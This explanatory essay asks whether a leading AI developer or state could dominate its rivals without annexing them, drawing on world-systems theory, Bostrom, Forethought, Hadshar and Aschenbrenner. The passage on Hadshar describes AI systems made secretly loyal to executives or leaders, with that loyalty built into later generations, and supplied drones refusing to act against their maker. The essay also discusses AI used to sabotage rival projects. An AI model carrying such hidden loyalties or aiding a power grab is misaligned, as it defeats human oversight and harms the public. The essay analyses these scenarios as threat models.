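# Could one AI developer or state end the balance among its rivals without annexing or formally controlling them?

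## What it would mean to end balance without annexing anyone

Rival states or companies are in a balance of power when none of them can impose its will on the others, because the others can resist it alone or together. The familiar way for a balance to end is conquest, in which the strongest state defeats, annexes and governs its neighbours. But a balance could also end with the rivals keeping their own governments, courts and borders while being unable to refuse what the strongest one wants. Students of empire have long described relations of this kind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether a big enough lead in AI, or in the computing power behind it, could give a state, or even a single company, this kind of power over its rivals.

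### Balance, and what AI might do to it

The coalitions against Napoleon are a plain example of balancing. France had the strongest army in Europe, and for years Napoleon dictated terms to neighbours he had beaten one at a time. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia fought him in one coalition after another until they overturned those terms. *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities (McCallion, 2024), sorts such resistance into internal balancing, where a state builds up its own forces, and external balancing, where it finds allies and tries to divide its enemies.

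Rivals need not be equal for a balance to exist. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1823 was already correcting the belief that they must be, explaining that a balance exists if some state or confederacy can counteract the strongest one. So a country can be well ahead of everybody in AI without having ended the balance. Whether its lead threatens the balance depends largely on compute, diffusion and the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

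Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Performance has tended to improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute, more data and larger models. The stock of chips also limits how many copies of a finished system can work at once. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal put the American share of global GPU cluster performance (a measure of AI computing power) at about 75 percent in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent.

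Diffusion is the spread of technology from the leader to everyone else, by copying, trade, hiring or theft. It favours followers, since copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies.

An intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. It could turn a small head start into a large gap before the technology spread to rivals. It is usually imagined as starting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, says the leader's resulting power would depend on how fast the progress runs, how long it lasts, and how far the leading project can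 manage without outsiders. Nobody knows any of these things. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

### The six checks

A check is anything that rivals, or a company's own government, can do to limit what the leader imposes. Six matter here.

1. **Copying the leader's technology.** Followers can study published results, take products apart, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on economic dominance, gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, which built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Sometimes an announcement is enough. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better the more computing it used to answer a question,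 it made such systems much easier for others to reproduce.

2. **Combining against the leader.** Rivals can pool their armies in an alliance or their economies in a trade bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the others would start with three times as much.

3. **Withholding inputs.** No country makes advanced chips by itself. An America cut off from the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could expand production.

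4. **Espionage and sabotage.** A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model itself. A rival that cannot steal them may still be able to hack a data centre or wreck a training run.

5. **Armed retaliation, above all nuclear.** A state that can still launch nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike can deter a much stronger one. McCallion notes the standing doubt about this: nobody is sure that a government would really risk suicide to save its political independence.

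6. **The authority of the host state.** This one applies only to companies. The government with legal power over an AI company can regulate it, direct it or take it over.

The checks overlap. A stolen model is also a copied one, and an embargo often needs an alliance to work. More worryingly for anyone relying on the number of checks, several could fail together. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets, so there will be no one to leak them or pass them to a rival. A developer far enough into an intelligence explosion should also find it easier to fend off hackers, which would leave only physical attack and a very strong trade embargo. The commenter offers no evidence that this would happen, and the argument assumes that a developer can stop its own AI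 systems from leaking. It does show how one cause might disable both copying and espionage.

### What formal independence is

Formal independence is a legal status for states, and a trade dispute produced an unusually clear definition of it. In 1931 Germany and Austria planned a customs union. The peace treaty of Saint-Germain barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations, and a 1922 protocol added related obligations. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised, by eight votes to seven according to Hansard's *HC Deb 16 September 1931 vol 256 cc812-3* (1931), that the union would be incompatible with the protocol.

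In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, Anzilotti agreed with the court's conclusion for different reasons. He defined Austria's independence as its existence as a separate state, "not subject to the authority of any other State or group of States". A state can be independent in this sense however burdensome its treaty restrictions are, and even if it depends on other states in practice, which he thought was already common and growing. A country could therefore buy all its AI from one foreign supplier, use it to run its hospitals and army, and remain fully independent in law.

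In *Of Nations Considered in Themselves*, the eighteenth-century jurist Vattel drew the line slightly differently. He counted a weak state as sovereign even if it paid tribute to a strong one or lived under its protection, so long as it kept the right to govern itself. But he did not count most of the peoples whom Rome honoured as friends and allies as sovereign, because although they had their own laws and magistrates, they "dared not of themselves either to make war or contract alliances". What they dared to do is a question of fact, whereas under Anzilotti's definition their independence would depend on whether they had a legal duty to obey Rome or merely thought it unwise to disobey. Anzilotti's definition suits the present question better, because if obeying out of weakness were enough to end a state's independence, the definition itself would rule out dominating an independent state.

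A company is formally independent if it has separate ownership and management. Here too the law tolerates a good deal of influence, so one company can depend heavily on another and still count as separate. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes three levels of control in British merger law: material influence, de facto control and legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, applied this scale to Microsoft, which had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In its *Full text decision* of March 2025, however, the CMA did not consider that this had become de facto control, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

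### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and power often slide from "far ahead" to "in charge". Four conditions need keeping apart.

| Condition | Can the leader impose an outcome? | Can rivals reverse it? | Are rivals legally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Hegemony | Often | Yes, with time or a coalition | Yes |
| Dominance without formal control | Yes | No, neither alone nor together | Yes |
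| Annexation | Yes, as the legal ruler | Only by revolt or liberation | No |

Segal's figures show a large American lead in computing power, but that lead alone doesn't establish whether Washington can make Beijing do anything. McCallion uses "hegemony" for dominance over all other states, while the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein meant the temporary predominance of one state within a system of competing sovereign states. The table uses Wallerstein's weaker sense because it leaves rivals able to recover.

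Dominance without formal control comes close to what historians call informal empire. The political scientist Michael Doyle defined empire as effective political control that some societies impose on others, according to Columbia Law School's (2025) summary of his work. Such control can be effective without legal title. According to *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, an article in the American Political Science Review, one sign of an imperial relationship is that divide and rule replaces the balance of power. Each weaker party has its own bargain with the centre, so a coalition against the centre may never form.

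A leader dominates its rivals without formally controlling them when it can impose an outcome they oppose, they cannot reverse that outcome alone or together, and they remain legally independent.

A leader could end the balance by dictating who may build advanced AI, even if it had no say over anyone's taxes or schools. That is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination achievable. But being unbeatable is not enough to end the balance. The historian Leopold von Ranke, whom McCallion quotes, called a state a great power if it could hold its own against all others combined, but a state can be safe from attack and still have no means of giving orders to others.

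A threat counts as a check if it makes the leader back down, even if the rivals would never have carried it out. The speed of reversal also matters, because rivals who need twenty years to undo something live under dominance for those twenty years, and some outcomes may become permanent in that time.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a country called Arden has come through an intelligence explosion a year ahead of everyone else. It announces that no other country may train a large AI model, and its systems break in and shut down any attempt. The other countries are furious, but they cannot copy Arden's best systems, which never leave its own data centres. Arden's economy is larger than all of theirs combined, and it makes everything it needs, including chips. Their spies and hackers have no success. They still have nuclear missiles, but Arden can disable so many before launch that the threat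 no longer deters it. This case passes the test because the other countries cannot stop Arden, yet they keep their own parliaments and ambassadors, and no Arden official has legal authority on their soil.

In another version of this case, everything is the same except that Arden still buys its chipmaking machines from Belmark, the only country that makes them. Belmark and its allies stop deliveries and recall the engineers who service the installed machines. Arden's chip factories begin to fail while its rivals expand theirs, and after eighteen months Arden drops the ban. On the day it gave in, Arden still had a large enough lead to make headlines and might fairly claim hegemony, but it fails the test because rivals acting together reversed the outcome.

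The two cases show how demanding the test is. Anyone who claims that a leader could dominate has to show that every available check would fail on the issue at stake, for as long as it matters, because one working check is enough to prevent dominance. This requirement alone does not make the claim improbable, since a single development might disable several checks at once, but evidence about one check, such as how fast rivals copy, cannot settle the matter.

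### Why a company is a different case from a state

OpenAI and Anthropic are each subject to a government, while the United States and China have no government above them. For this reason, Forethought ranks a private company as the kind of AGI developer least likely to become a de facto world government, behind a single government's project and an international consortium. The company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take control once it sees what is happening.

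The United States may already have the legal tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used those powers to take up all the computing resources that the largest training runs need, private companies could no longer carry out such runs, even without being nationalised.

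A government can have authority over a company and still depend on it. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Segal, the American military was using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran at the same time. He thinks it is still an open question whether the firms or the state should govern AI. Forethought's essay on economic dominance describes how a company might exploit that kind of reliance by lobbying hard, fighting antitrust cases in court, and making the government too dependent on its services to risk disrupting them. The essay still rates a single company outgrowing the world as unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible".

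A company's power also varies from one government to the next. Segal notes that the big technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A firm might therefore dictate terms to a small country while remaining entirely subject to its home government. That government has no particular reason to protect the small country and may welcome the leverage.

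The host state's authority is therefore an unreliable protection for foreign rivals. Forethought expects that if a private company were first to build AGI, its government would step in and the result would be a hastily set up government-led project. That would end the company's bid for dominance, but its systems would then belong to a state, which has no host government to restrain it. Other countries would have only the remaining five checks to rely on.

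## World-systems and international relations theory on dominance without empire

Sociologists and political scientists have argued for decades about how far a state can dominate other states without ruling them. They wrote about fleets, textiles and currencies, so their conclusions apply to AI only if the same causes are at work.

### One economy, many states

World-systems analysis is a school of historical sociology that studies the world economy as a single unit instead of country by country. Immanuel Wallerstein, who pioneered it in the 1970s, distinguished world-economies from world-empires. A world-economy has one division of labour but many states, so people depend on the work of others whom their own rulers do not govern, while a world-empire has a single political authority. He says in *World-Systems Analysis* (2004) that earlier world-economies either fell apart or became empires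 through conquest, and that only the modern one, which took shape in the sixteenth century, has lasted.

The strong states in a world-economy are rivals, and normally none of them can automatically get its way. Wallerstein calls this a balance of power, and he sees two ways for an ambitious state to change it. The state can try to turn the world-economy into a world-empire, as Charles V, Napoleon and Hitler did without success. Or it can become hegemonic, as the Netherlands, Britain and the United States each did for a while. A hegemonic state sets the rules between states, leads the world in production, commerce and finance, and gets its way politically with little use of force, though it has plenty in reserve.

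Hegemony in Wallerstein's sense is a strong form of dominance. In *Entering Global Anarchy*, he describes America's Cold War allies as clients "hardly less subservient" than the Soviet satellites. He puts Washington's success in getting its way with its capitalist competitors, and even with Moscow, at 95 percent, which is surely a figure of speech. All those competitors were sovereign states. The main difference between Wallerstein's hegemony and dominance without formal control is therefore that rivals can recover from hegemony, and he thinks they always do.

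### How a state gains hegemony and loses it

*The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter surveying the literature, summarizes Wallerstein's account of how a state gains and loses hegemony, from his essay *The Three Instances of Hegemony* (1983). The state first gains an edge in farming and industry so large that its firms can beat foreign firms in their home markets. It then gains an edge in commerce, and then in finance. This order is plausible because cheap goods give merchants something to carry, and trading profits give bankers something to lend. The state later loses its edges in the same order, and hegemony is the short period when it has all three at once.

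The Dutch fit this quite well. Around 1660, three-quarters of Europe's seagoing merchant ships sailed under their flag. Amsterdam remained the centre of investment finance after the Dutch fell behind in shipping and trade.

Wallerstein argues that each hegemonic state needed a long and very destructive war, as well as better firms, to secure its position: the Dutch in 1618–48, the British in 1792–1815 and the Americans in 1914–45. Each had been reluctant to pay for a large army and built one only to face a land power that seemed to be trying to create a world-empire. After the war, the winner reorganised relations among states to suit itself, as the United States did with the United Nations and the Bretton Woods monetary system. It also advocated free trade, which benefited it because its firms were the most efficient.

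This position weakens in large part because competitors copy the leading state's industries. Firms in that state usually hold what Wallerstein calls quasi-monopolies, with few enough competitors to keep profits high. Their governments help with patents, subsidies, import restrictions and generous purchasing. But the firms that lose out can persuade other governments to back competitors, and Wallerstein estimates that a quasi-monopoly lasts perhaps thirty years. Textiles came mainly from England and a few of its neighbours in 1800, but by 2000 virtually every part of the world made them, at very little profit.

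Costs also rise at home. Terence Hopkins and Wallerstein argued in 1979 that a leading state has to make concessions to its workers to keep production high, so wages climb while its technical edge is disappearing. The leader also has to spend heavily on armed forces, which make enemies, while other states improve their industries. Eventually it has to use force where a threat used to be enough, which costs even more and is taken by everyone as a sign of weakness. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, who belong to a rival school, also point to debt. Cheap credit helped the winners of these wars defeat countries with larger populations and economies, but each victory left them with permanently higher debt.

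Wallerstein dates Dutch hegemony from 1625 to 1672, British hegemony from 1815 to 1873 and American hegemony from 1945 to 1967. These periods lasted between 22 and 58 years. Rivals recovered every time, but a foreign minister who resented Britain's rules in 1815 would almost certainly have died before British hegemony ended.

### Why bids for world-empire failed

Wallerstein argues that capitalists need more than one state. Firms use friendly governments to protect their profits and escape hostile ones by moving their business elsewhere. In a world-empire, they would have no other state to move to, and the rulers could put their own aims ahead of the firms' profits. So whenever a state seemed intent on building a world-empire, most of the important firms eventually became hostile to it. The same firms can be content with a hegemonic state, because it provides stability and they can still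 move their business to other states.

Armies defeated Napoleon and Hitler, so this argument needs evidence that the coalitions fought better, or had more to fight with, because firms had turned against the would-be emperor. A general claim about what capitalism needs does not provide that evidence.

Peter Gowan's *Contemporary Intra-Core Relations and World Systems Theory* (2004) argues that Wallerstein rules out a capitalist world-empire by definition, because he takes world-empires to depend on tribute and capitalism to depend on market exchange. Gowan can imagine firms in many countries welcoming a dominant state, provided it strengthened employers against workers everywhere, opened poorer countries to investment, and made foreign executives richer than their own governments had.

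Wallerstein thinks quasi-monopolies depend on the patronage of strong states, so an AI company's bid for dominance would partly be a government's bid. AI companies may depend on states less than textile or drug companies do. A developer that keeps its model's weights secret has less need of a government to enforce its patents, although it still needs one to punish people who steal the weights.

### Factories or fleets

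The political scientist George Modelski also saw a succession of leading states, but he emphasised politics and sea power. He listed Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain twice, and then the United States, with each turn lasting about a century. A leader emerges from a global war with command of the seas and keeps order until it weakens and competitors appear. Modelski preferred to call this leadership rather than hegemony because he thought such states often acted in the common interest.

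The disagreement affects how they date Dutch dominance. Wallerstein attributes Dutch hegemony to the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which was mostly fought on land. Modelski has the Dutch winning their global war by 1609, before the Thirty Years' War began. The history of the word "hegemony" favours Modelski, though that may not count for much. Wilkinson (2008), in *Hêgemonía*, finds that in classical usage it meant a military and political hierarchy, and wealth was only a means to it.

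*Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History* (Boswell 1995) combines the two accounts. New industries cluster in one country and pay for a dominant navy. Modelski and Thompson had themselves accepted this link by then. In Boswell's model, such military leadership is necessary but not sufficient for hegemony. Portugal in 1517–41 and Britain in 1714–39 both had the dominant navy and a concentration of the most important industries, yet neither was hegemonic over the whole system.

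Boswell thinks they lacked an international order that other states kept following out of habit and interest. He calls this effect institutional inertia. It slows the spread of innovations to rivals, which is why hegemony lasts as long as it does. It also makes the leader slow to adopt later innovations, because so much of its money and so many of its institutions are tied to the old ones. The next cluster of industries therefore tends to appear elsewhere.

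An AI lead could give a state both a leading industry and a military advantage, but Boswell's evidence suggests that a state with both might still not dominate the world system.

### Controlling a government or writing the rules

Doyle's *Empires* (1986) defines empire as effective political control, which can be formal or informal. In a formal empire the imperial state governs directly, whereas in an informal one it works through a local government that is legally independent but in fact subordinate. Scholars disagree about whether Britain's influence over Argentina in the nineteenth century was informal empire. Doyle distinguishes both types from hegemony, in which the stronger state controls its allies' foreign policy but largely leaves their domestic affairs alone, as Sparta did.

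Wallerstein's hegemony is different again, because it consists mainly of setting rules for everybody. A country sets the rules when nobody can sell AI products anywhere that ignore its technical standards. If it can also make a foreign parliament repeal a law on AI, it controls the other country's policy, and the relationship starts to look like informal empire.

Strong states can informally control weak countries without ending the balance among themselves. Wallerstein describes strong states pressing weak ones to admit their firms, keep acceptable people in office and follow their lead in international organisations. This is close to Doyle's informal empire, and it went on throughout the hegemonies Wallerstein lists. The balance survived because the strong states could still resist one another.

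Gowan claims that the United States did this to strong states too. After 1945 each of its rich allies had its main security tie with Washington rather than with another ally. The United States also controlled the sea routes that carried their oil, and it could push the dollar up or down against their currencies. A state that controls a network others rely on can threaten to cut them off, which political scientists call weaponized interdependence. But Gowan thinks the United States mostly didn't need orders or threats, because it had arranged its allies' circumstances so that they came to want what it wanted. He calls such an arrangement an Empire-System.

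Boswell (2004), in *American World Empire or Declining Hegemony*, replied that Gowan had described hegemony very well but mislabeled it empire. He argued that empire requires explicit control, while hegemony requires only dependence. He also thought America's hold was weakening. In the figures he used for 1999, the United States had 28 percent of the world economy and the European Union had 30 percent, although the United States had about 60 percent of the naval power with global reach. Most Europeans opposed the invasion of Iraq, and Britain was the only European state to give it major support.

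Boswell is right that a leader imposes nothing on allies who want what it wants, so the cases that matter are those where allies objected. Iraq is one, and it is less comforting than Boswell suggests. France and Germany could refuse to take part, but they could not stop the invasion or undo it. Gowan gives another from the 1970s, when Washington ended the dollar's link to gold despite what he says was the opposition of every other core state. The world ended up on a dollar standard that the American government could manage for its own purposes. The euro, which Boswell counts as the dollar's first real competitor as a world currency, arrived more than twenty years later.

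In these cases, Washington seems to have dominated its allies on single issues while they remained legally independent. It was far from being able to impose whatever it liked, since the same allies kept defying it on other issues.

### When a coalition stops being practical

Zartman, in *The Quest for Order in World Politics*, asks whether an imbalance of power can be stable or whether the system needs an equilibrium. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority protects states from one another, so any state that wants to survive has to look after itself and has most reason to fear the strongest state. States therefore build up their own strength or join together against the leader. Waltz expected each balance to break down eventually and a new one to replace it.

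He later conceded that his theory could not predict how long balance would take to return. The theory is therefore compatible with a leader dominating for the next forty-nine years and balance returning in the fiftieth. Whether balances have in fact recurred is a historical question.

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth disputed many scholars' expectation that other powers would start balancing against the United States. He argued that earlier leading states provoked coalitions because they were not very far ahead. Beyond a certain concentration of power, balancing takes so many resources and is so unlikely to work that second-rank states do better by getting along with the leader. Geography also helps the United States, because China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have strong neighbours, and any of them that armed itself against Washington would alarm those neighbours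 first. Wohlforth said this was not a global empire, because power was not concentrated enough for the United States to rule the other states.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a leader holds 45 percent of all capability and five rivals hold 11 percent each. Together the rivals hold 55 percent and outweigh the leader, but if one stays out, the other four hold only 44 percent. In general, if the leader's share is *L* and *n* equal rivals divide the rest, a coalition outweighs the leader only if it has more than *nL*/(1 − *L*) members. In this example that is about 4.1, so all five rivals must join.

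| Leader's share | Share of each of five rivals | Rivals needed to outweigh the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 3, with 42% |
| 40% | 12% | 4, with 48% |
| 45% | 11% | 5, with 55% |
| 50% | 10% | Impossible: all 5 only tie |

A gain of only five points, from 40 to 45 percent, makes every rival indispensable to the coalition. If each rival has a 90 percent chance of joining, whatever the others do, the chance of getting at least four of the five is about 92 percent, while the chance of getting all five is about 59 percent. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a government that knows the coalition will fail without it may be more willing to join. But the leader also knows that it has to win over only one rival, and it could offer that rival access to its best AI systems in exchange for neutrality.

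Poor coordination also weakens a coalition, because allies have separate commands, incompatible equipment and different aims. If these problems waste more than about 18 percent of the five rivals' combined strength, the full coalition falls behind a leader with 45 percent. Gowan's hub and spokes could therefore help a leader, since allies whose main tie is with Washington have less practice at acting together without it.

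The most obvious limit of this arithmetic is that nobody has a single measure of capability. If computing power were the measure, the American share would be far beyond the threshold in the example, yet China could plainly still resist the United States. Rivals also do not need to outweigh the leader for every purpose. Four rivals with 44 percent might lose a contest for control of the seas and still defend their own territory. The sum also omits the ability to withhold inputs, though the only producer of an essential machine may matter more than a large ally. Beyond Wohlforth's threshold, combining against the leader is no longer practical, but the leader may still face other checks.

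### Which causes of decay an AI lead could remove

Neither Wallerstein nor his critics were writing about AI, so applying their theories to it requires inference. The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn argued that to end the balance of power among the rich countries, a state would have to break up coalitions, prevent military technology from spreading, stop other sovereign states from overtaking it through experimentation, and keep international business on its side. He thought this impossible in the modern world.

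Gowan argues that the leader can let technology spread as long as it stays far enough ahead to deter a challenge. AI could make that much easier. Suppose rivals can copy everything the leader does, but always a year late. If the best systems double in capability every year, the leader's are twice as capable as its rivals'. If they double every three months, the leader's are sixteen times as capable, even though rivals copy just as quickly. When progress slows, the same one-year delay gives the leader a smaller and smaller advantage, and Wallerstein's process of decay can resume.

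Rising wages are probably the cause that AI could weaken most. AI systems do not demand higher pay when their employer's profits rise, so if they did most of the work, the mechanism that Hopkins and Wallerstein described would largely disappear. However, suppliers of chipmaking machines, electricity or minerals could drive up the leader's costs instead. They have a strong incentive to charge it more, and foreign suppliers' governments may encourage them to.

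The military burden would be lighter if AI made weapons cheaper or made the economy grow faster than the debt. But Wallerstein argued that the military role causes resentment as well as expense. Cheaper coercion would still be resented, and a leader might use it more often. How much the resentment mattered would depend on whether other states could act on it.

The institutional inertia Boswell describes is harder to judge. A leader that has spent enormous sums on one type of chip and one training method may be slow to notice a better approach, and a follower that has invested less has less to lose by trying it. The leader could use its own AI systems to help find alternatives, but it would still have managers and shareholders who stand to lose from adopting them.

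Each hegemonic state on Wallerstein's list also came out of a war that had ruined many of its competitors, an advantage that an AI lead does not bring. In the figures Boswell used, the American share of world output reached about 35 percent during the Second World War and had fallen to about 22 percent by 1998, after Europe and Japan had rebuilt. A state that pulled ahead in AI during peacetime would face rivals whose factories, universities and armies were intact, so it would need a larger lead to put them in the position Germany and Japan were in after 1945.

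The remaining obstacle is formal independence itself. A sovereign state can tax its citizens, subsidise its own AI developers and protect them from foreign competition, which is how Wallerstein's quasi-monopolies usually end. The leader cannot stop this just by being richer or having better models. It would have to know about the rival projects and be able to shut them down, or deter the other government from starting them. Gowan thinks effective control over what happens inside sovereign states is possible, though he admits that many people would call it a contradiction in terms. His examples mostly concern alliances, currencies and the opening of markets. Preventing a determined government from building data centres on its own soil would be much harder than any of those.

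## Arguments that AI could concentrate power this far

Most of the theorists of hegemony expected a leading state's advantage to wear away as rivals caught up. Several writers on AI think a big enough lead could stop rivals from catching up. Their arguments are about what might happen once AI systems take over AI research, so they can't be tested directly against history, and they depend heavily on whether each step follows from the one before.

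### World domination without annexation

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to enable its holder to dominate the world. A state could have such a lead and still leave other countries' borders unchanged. It could also lose the advantage if it waited and rivals caught up.

*Superintelligence 7*, a discussion in Katja Grace's online reading group (2014) on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes a debate over whether the United States had such an advantage just after 1945. One reader thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before Moscow recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, so losing a few cities would probably not have finished it. Nobody can settle this, but the American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested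 its own bomb. Even if the first reader was right, the United States did not keep its advantage.

A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

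Only some singletons would leave states formally independent. A world republic with legal authority over its members would end their independence in Anzilotti's sense. Under the discreet machine, every government could keep collecting taxes and guarding its borders, provided it never tried anything the machine would stop. A leader could also end the balance without becoming a singleton, as the invented case of Arden showed.

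Bostrom says the damage from a single bad state is limited when competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, people emigrate, or foreign technology spreads into it. None of these would help against a bad singleton, because there would be nothing outside it. He thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanent, although wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

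Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence about whether one state could form a singleton by pulling ahead in AI, because states agreed to join the League of Nations and the United Nations, which he calls the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government. His more relevant argument is that a leader with a decisive lead could use it to prevent others from catching up, above all in the technologies its security depends on.

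### What would make a leading project so powerful

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts with the question of whose instructions the first AGI would follow. The obvious arrangement gives the final say to the governing board of the project that builds it, and the board would then also control any systems the AGI went on to build. Forethought suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop rival projects through sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought acknowledges that this list is speculative.

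The duration of the explosion matters as well as its speed. Suppose AI systems double in capability every month once they take over research, and a rival that starts from the same level begins doubling six months after the leader. If the explosion stops after three months, the leader's systems are never more than eight times as capable as the rival's, and the rival catches up by month nine. If it lasts a year, the leader's systems are 64 times as capable from month six to month twelve, and the rival doesn't catch up until month eighteen.

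In both versions, the rival catches up unless the leader uses its advantage to stop it. So a temporary lead has to be large enough, and last long enough, for the leader to make it permanent.

Forethought's other condition is concentration, meaning how little the project depends on outsiders. Foreign governments could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components unless they receive a copy of the model's weights. If they got one, several countries would have the same system and the balance would remain.

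A consortium of governments would be harder to bargain with than a single state because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Forethought favours a consortium of democracies partly because its members could resist any one of them that turned authoritarian. Countries outside the consortium would still lose their ability to check its members.

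Forethought wants the excluded countries to receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. They might well stay legally independent on those terms. But the reassurances would be hard to make credible, because the checks that usually penalize a country for breaking a promise to another would have failed.

### Power grabs, wealth and confusion

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects messier routes to matter too. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, she describes three dynamics. People could use AI to seize control of institutions, some actors could become rich enough to bypass them, and most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. She worries most about these in combination.

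The power grabs Hadshar describes mostly take place within one country. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him personally. A company's executives might make their AI systems secretly loyal to them, with each generation of systems building that loyalty into the next. Either could change who rules a country, but foreign rivals would keep their armies and alliances. Hadshar accepts that the path from controlling one institution to controlling all important decisions could be long.

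A company, though, faces one check that a state does not, which is its own government. Seizing that government would remove the check. Foreign governments that had bought military systems from the company might also be exposed. An air force could find that its drones would not fly against the company that supplied them. The country would remain legally independent, but it could not recover until it had replaced the drones.

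The economic dynamic Hadshar describes comes closest to dominance without formal control. An AI developer with a monopoly on the best systems might grow until it was richer than the rest of the world combined, which her colleague Tom Davidson calls "outgrowing the world". She writes that today's institutions might continue, but it isn't clear that they could enact important decisions the developer disliked. Rivals would not recover because the developer would keep growing faster.

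She also worries about governments coming to depend on AI revenue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she compares them with oil states, putting oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30 percent in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. A government with such income has less reason to listen to its citizens, but it would not necessarily obey the AI companies. Saudi Arabia depended heavily on oil and came to own Aramco, its main oil producer. A government that drew most of its budget from one AI company would have a similar motive to take it over, if it still could.

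The third dynamic matters because governments cannot form a coalition against a danger they have not noticed. Developers might work in secret, or progress might be too fast to follow. People might also rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, and powerful actors might run persuasion campaigns. Hadshar calls this dynamic the least studied of the three and acknowledges that AI could also make facts much easier to check. Foreign governments would probably be harder to confuse than voters, since they have intelligence services and only a few officials need to understand the situation. They would be more vulnerable if those officials relied on the leader's AI for analysis.

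Hadshar's interviewer raised the objection that almost nobody wants power to be this concentrated, not even most people who are powerful now. Hadshar replied that existing checks evolved to work at human speed, and that an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for them or leave people too confused to coordinate. She added that some companies and countries already seem to be seeking dominance, whether or not it is in their interest.

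*Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional story in which an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and a council of officials and executives decides which other countries receive AI assistance. Every foreign government still exists. But Chinese competitors start their own intelligence explosions within months of Apex, and the story doesn't explain why China then stagnates, which is the step that would have to end the balance.

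### The dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One of them, the dominance doctrine, holds that the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field) will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect automated AI research to turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. They expect the leader then to use its AI to develop new weapons and cyberattacks and build huge numbers of drones, and finally to stop all other AI programmes by threat or attack.

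Supporters say that once research is automated, the gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. That holds only until progress slows. Rivals stay behind for good only if the leader intervenes to keep them there, so the argument depends mostly on that last part of the doctrine.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a rival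 with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

The Gulf War is a fair example of power without annexation, since the coalition left Saddam Hussein's government in place. But it is a poor guide to whether rivals could combine against a leader, because the stronger side had a broad coalition and Iraq had no major ally. A country that pulled ahead in AI might have the coalition against it.

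The outcome Aschenbrenner hopes for would also leave rivals legally independent. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs if they accepted limits on its spread. China would keep its government, territory and seat at the United Nations, but would give up the means of catching up in the technology that he says decides wars.

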